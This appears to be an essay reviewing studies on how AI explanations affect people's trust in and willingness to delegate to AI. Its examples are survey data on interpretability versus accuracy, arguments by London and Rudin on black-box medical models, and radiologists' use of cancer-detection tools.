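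Explanations can also mislead people about when to trust an AI. The AI may give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. It may also, as Fok and Weld note, give a bad reason for a right answer, leading a person to reject advice she should have taken.

The same explanations can affect people differently depending on their expertise. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study in which non-experts and primary care providers diagnosed skin diseases with several explainable AI systems. The non-experts became more accurate, but largely because they deferred to the AI. They trusted a language model's explanations whether right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Wrong advice did not mislead the primary care providers, who did best when they saw only the AI's prediction.

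If explanations raise some people's trust and lower other people's, trust ratings should vary more among people who see explanations, even when the average is the same. Researchers could check this in existing data. In some experiments on advice, explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. This suggests that opposing effects cancelling out explain unchanged accuracy better than they explain unchanged reliance.

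### Wanting explanations for other purposes

People may care a great deal about an AI's reasons without intending to use them to decide whether to delegate. They may want to hold somebody responsible, check that a decision was fair, or learn to do the task themselves.

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies that surveyed 2,475 people. In the first, 170 people rated how important it was that AI be explainable in 20 uses, from reviewing parole to organising photographs. Half read that the AI made recommendations to a person, and half that it decided on the person's behalf. The median rating was 4 out of 5 in both groups, with no significant difference between them. If people valued explanations mainly for helping them accept or reject advice, they might have rated explainability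 as less important when the AI made the decision. The comparison is only suggestive, because people may also want more explanation from an AI that acts alone, and the two tendencies could have offset each other.

Another of the studies indicates that fairness matters. Its 84 participants thought explanations were more important when an AI was distributing something scarce, such as vaccines, whether the stakes were high or low. Nussberger and colleagues connect this result to research in which people wanted to know that an allocation had been fair. A patient refused a vaccine has a reason to ask for an explanation even though she had no say in whether an AI would decide.

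Concern about responsibility can make people reluctant to delegate, but it may also encourage them to do so. Nussberger and colleagues describe a plan for distributing Covid-19 vaccines that put administrators ahead of frontline healthcare workers. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", which turned out to be a fairly simple set of hand-written rules. An official who expects criticism may therefore be glad to delegate to a system that nobody seems to understand, while the people affected by its decisions demand an explanation.

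People may also want an AI's reasons in order to learn. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that medical practitioners can improve their practice by engaging with an AI's reasons, and that developers should design medical AI to make this possible. A trainee doctor who wants to learn has good cause to ask for reasons and to keep making diagnoses herself, so more persuasive reasons would not necessarily lead her to delegate more.

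One way to test this account would be to let people delegate a task irrevocably and then offer them an explanation. If they were no longer interested in one, they had probably wanted it to help them decide whether to delegate.

### Accuracy against interpretability

Nussberger and colleagues also examined how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. A sample of 261 Americans rated explanations as more than moderately important for AI models with accuracies from 60% to 90%. But accuracy and interpretability can conflict, so two further studies, with 112 and 1,344 participants, asked people to trade one for the other by moving a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate.

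People leaned towards accuracy over explanations in both studies, by about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint (calculated from the published test statistics). They leaned further when the stakes were high, although that difference was extremely small in the larger study. High stakes therefore made people call explanations more important, but also made them slightly more willing to give explanations up for accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have made it more attractive. The study also measured attitudes, and participants did not have to use the AI they preferred.

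*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in the United Kingdom, each with 18 members, that spent five days comparing AI systems. The jurors favoured accuracy in healthcare, but in other settings they valued explainability as much or more. One of their reasons was that explanations give people a chance to learn and improve their prospects, for example after being turned down for a job.

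The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that when knowledge of causes is very incomplete, it can matter more that researchers have verified a system's accuracy than that anyone can explain its results. Some critics believe that a system which recommends a treatment should be able to justify it with medical principles and causes. London replies that much of medicine does not meet that standard, because doctors may have good evidence that a treatment works without fully knowing why.

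Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can understand. In her view, trying to explain an opaque model afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do catastrophic harm. She gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision where an interpretable model could replace an opaque one.

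Much of the disagreement is about whether interpretability reduces accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues note that it does so only sometimes. London's argument is no reason for a hospital to choose an opaque model over an interpretable one that is just as accurate. The disagreement is also about whether systems that were accurate in past tests will stay accurate. Nussberger and colleagues cite the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who calls answers gained without understanding "intellectual debt". A drug that works for unknown reasons can have dangerous side effects when taken with another drug, and AI systems that work well separately might also fail in combination.

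London thinks evidence of accuracy can be enough, and Rudin thinks explaining an opaque model is no substitute for a model people can understand. Neither view offers much support for adding an explanation to an opaque model to persuade people to use it.

### Where understanding makes a difference

Some of the best evidence that explanations can increase willingness to delegate comes from medicine. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five experiments with 2,699 people. The experiments found that people are reluctant to use medical algorithms partly because they feel they understand doctors better than algorithms, and that this feeling is partly an illusion.

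Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) argue in *The Human Black-Box* that people have an illusion of understanding human decisions better than algorithmic ones. Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* describes an experiment that exposed the same illusion. Participants rated how well they understood how a dermatologist or an algorithm makes a decision, tried to explain it, and then rated their understanding again. Those who tried to explain the dermatologist's decision lowered their rating, while those who tried to explain the algorithm's did not, apparently because they already knew they did not understand it.

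Cadario and colleagues then gave some participants a brief explanation of how the doctor or algorithm reaches a decision. The table, from a poster by Cadario (2020), shows average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| | Doctor, no explanation | Doctor, explanation | Algorithm, no explanation | Algorithm, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of understanding | 5.31 | 5.79 | 4.20 | 5.71 |
| Intention to use | 5.18 | 5.32 | 4.61 | 5.31 |

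With the explanation, participants were as willing to use the algorithm as to use the doctor. Their intention to use the algorithm was 0.70 points higher than without the explanation, a far clearer effect than in most of the experiments on advice. A study of 14,013 people, which used Google advertisements for a skin cancer app, also found that such explanations worked.

This is compatible with the 2019 survey, which did not measure the feeling of understanding. It also supports the argument about timing, because the explanation described how the algorithm works in general and so could influence people before they had a diagnosis. But Cadario and colleagues increased people's feeling of understanding, which may be as illusory for an algorithm as it is for a doctor. Part of the effect could also have come from the explanation making the algorithm seem more competent. A similar explanation might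 have attracted people to a much worse algorithm.

Understanding can matter even when the stakes are trivial. In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) compared how well a computer, strangers, friends and family could predict which jokes a person would find funny. The study used 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends, according to *It's No Joke*, a summary of the research. The computer did better than the human predictors, but people were still averse to relying on it. Yeomans and colleagues attribute this partly to a belief that human recommendations are easier to understand. As Nussberger and colleagues describe the results, people who found the system opaque avoided it even when they knew it was more accurate. This is evidence that explanations can still matter for a system with a good record.

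Professionals can respond to opaque AI in different ways. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in a large American hospital who used AI tools to diagnose lung and breast cancer and determine bone age. The cancer radiologists first reached their own judgement, then looked at the AI's. The two often differed, and because the tools gave no reasons, the disagreement made the radiologists less certain.

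Only the lung radiologists consistently took the AI's results into account. They zoomed in on each area the tool had marked, adjusted the contrast and compared earlier scans, then accepted or overruled the result. "It's worth the extra time in my mind," one of them said. When the results failed to load one afternoon, another radiologist messaged and then phoned a technician before reluctantly writing her report without them. In the other two departments, radiologists regularly ignored the AI or accepted its results without much thought.

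### Liability, unfamiliar systems and missing feedback

Professional liability might explain why understanding matters in some of these cases, since people who answer for a decision need to be able to defend it. One lung radiologist told Lebovitz and colleagues, "At the end of the day, you're still responsible." But the breast radiologists were also responsible for their diagnoses and did not investigate the AI's results in the same way, so liability is not sufficient. It is not necessary either, because understanding mattered to Cadario's and Yeomans's participants, who had no professional responsibility.

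Unfamiliarity fits the findings on patients and the joke recommender better, because people who have never used an algorithm for a task have little besides a description to go on. But the opacity of the hospital's lung and breast cancer tools still troubled the radiologists several years after the hospital bought them.

Missing feedback could plausibly contribute to the aversion to algorithms in cancer diagnosis, where a patient can't immediately tell whether the algorithm was right. It does not explain why people avoided the joke recommender despite knowing its record. The speed-dating experiments are a problem for the accounts based on unfamiliarity and on missing feedback, because explanations had at most a small effect even though participants faced an unfamiliar AI and half of them received no feedback.

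In both the medical and joke studies, people compared a machine with a human whose reasoning seemed easier to understand. Cadario and colleagues' explanation removed the machine's apparent disadvantage. In the speed-dating and apartment experiments, by contrast, participants already had their own estimate and only had to decide how far to adjust it. Understanding may therefore matter more when people choose who should do a task than when they weigh a single piece of advice. If so, explanations should have less effect when no human is available, or when people have first noticed how little they understand the human. Researchers could test the second prediction by having participants try to explain a doctor's reasoning before choosing between the doctor and an algorithm.

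The radiologists do not fit this pattern, because they were not choosing between providers. The lung radiologists may have differed from the breast radiologists because they could check the AI's results more easily. Much of the difficulty in reading a lung scan is finding small nodules among hundreds of similar spots. Once a tool has marked one, a radiologist can examine it closely, which is easier than searching for it, just as checking a highlighted path through a large maze is easier than finding one. Breast radiologists struggled more to judge whether an abnormality was malignant, which a mark on the image did not settle. They also typically evaluated more than 100 patients a day, averaging less than three minutes each. Lebovitz and colleagues studied a single hospital, so their observations can't separate the effects of the task, the workload and the lung radiologists' high opinion of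 their tool.
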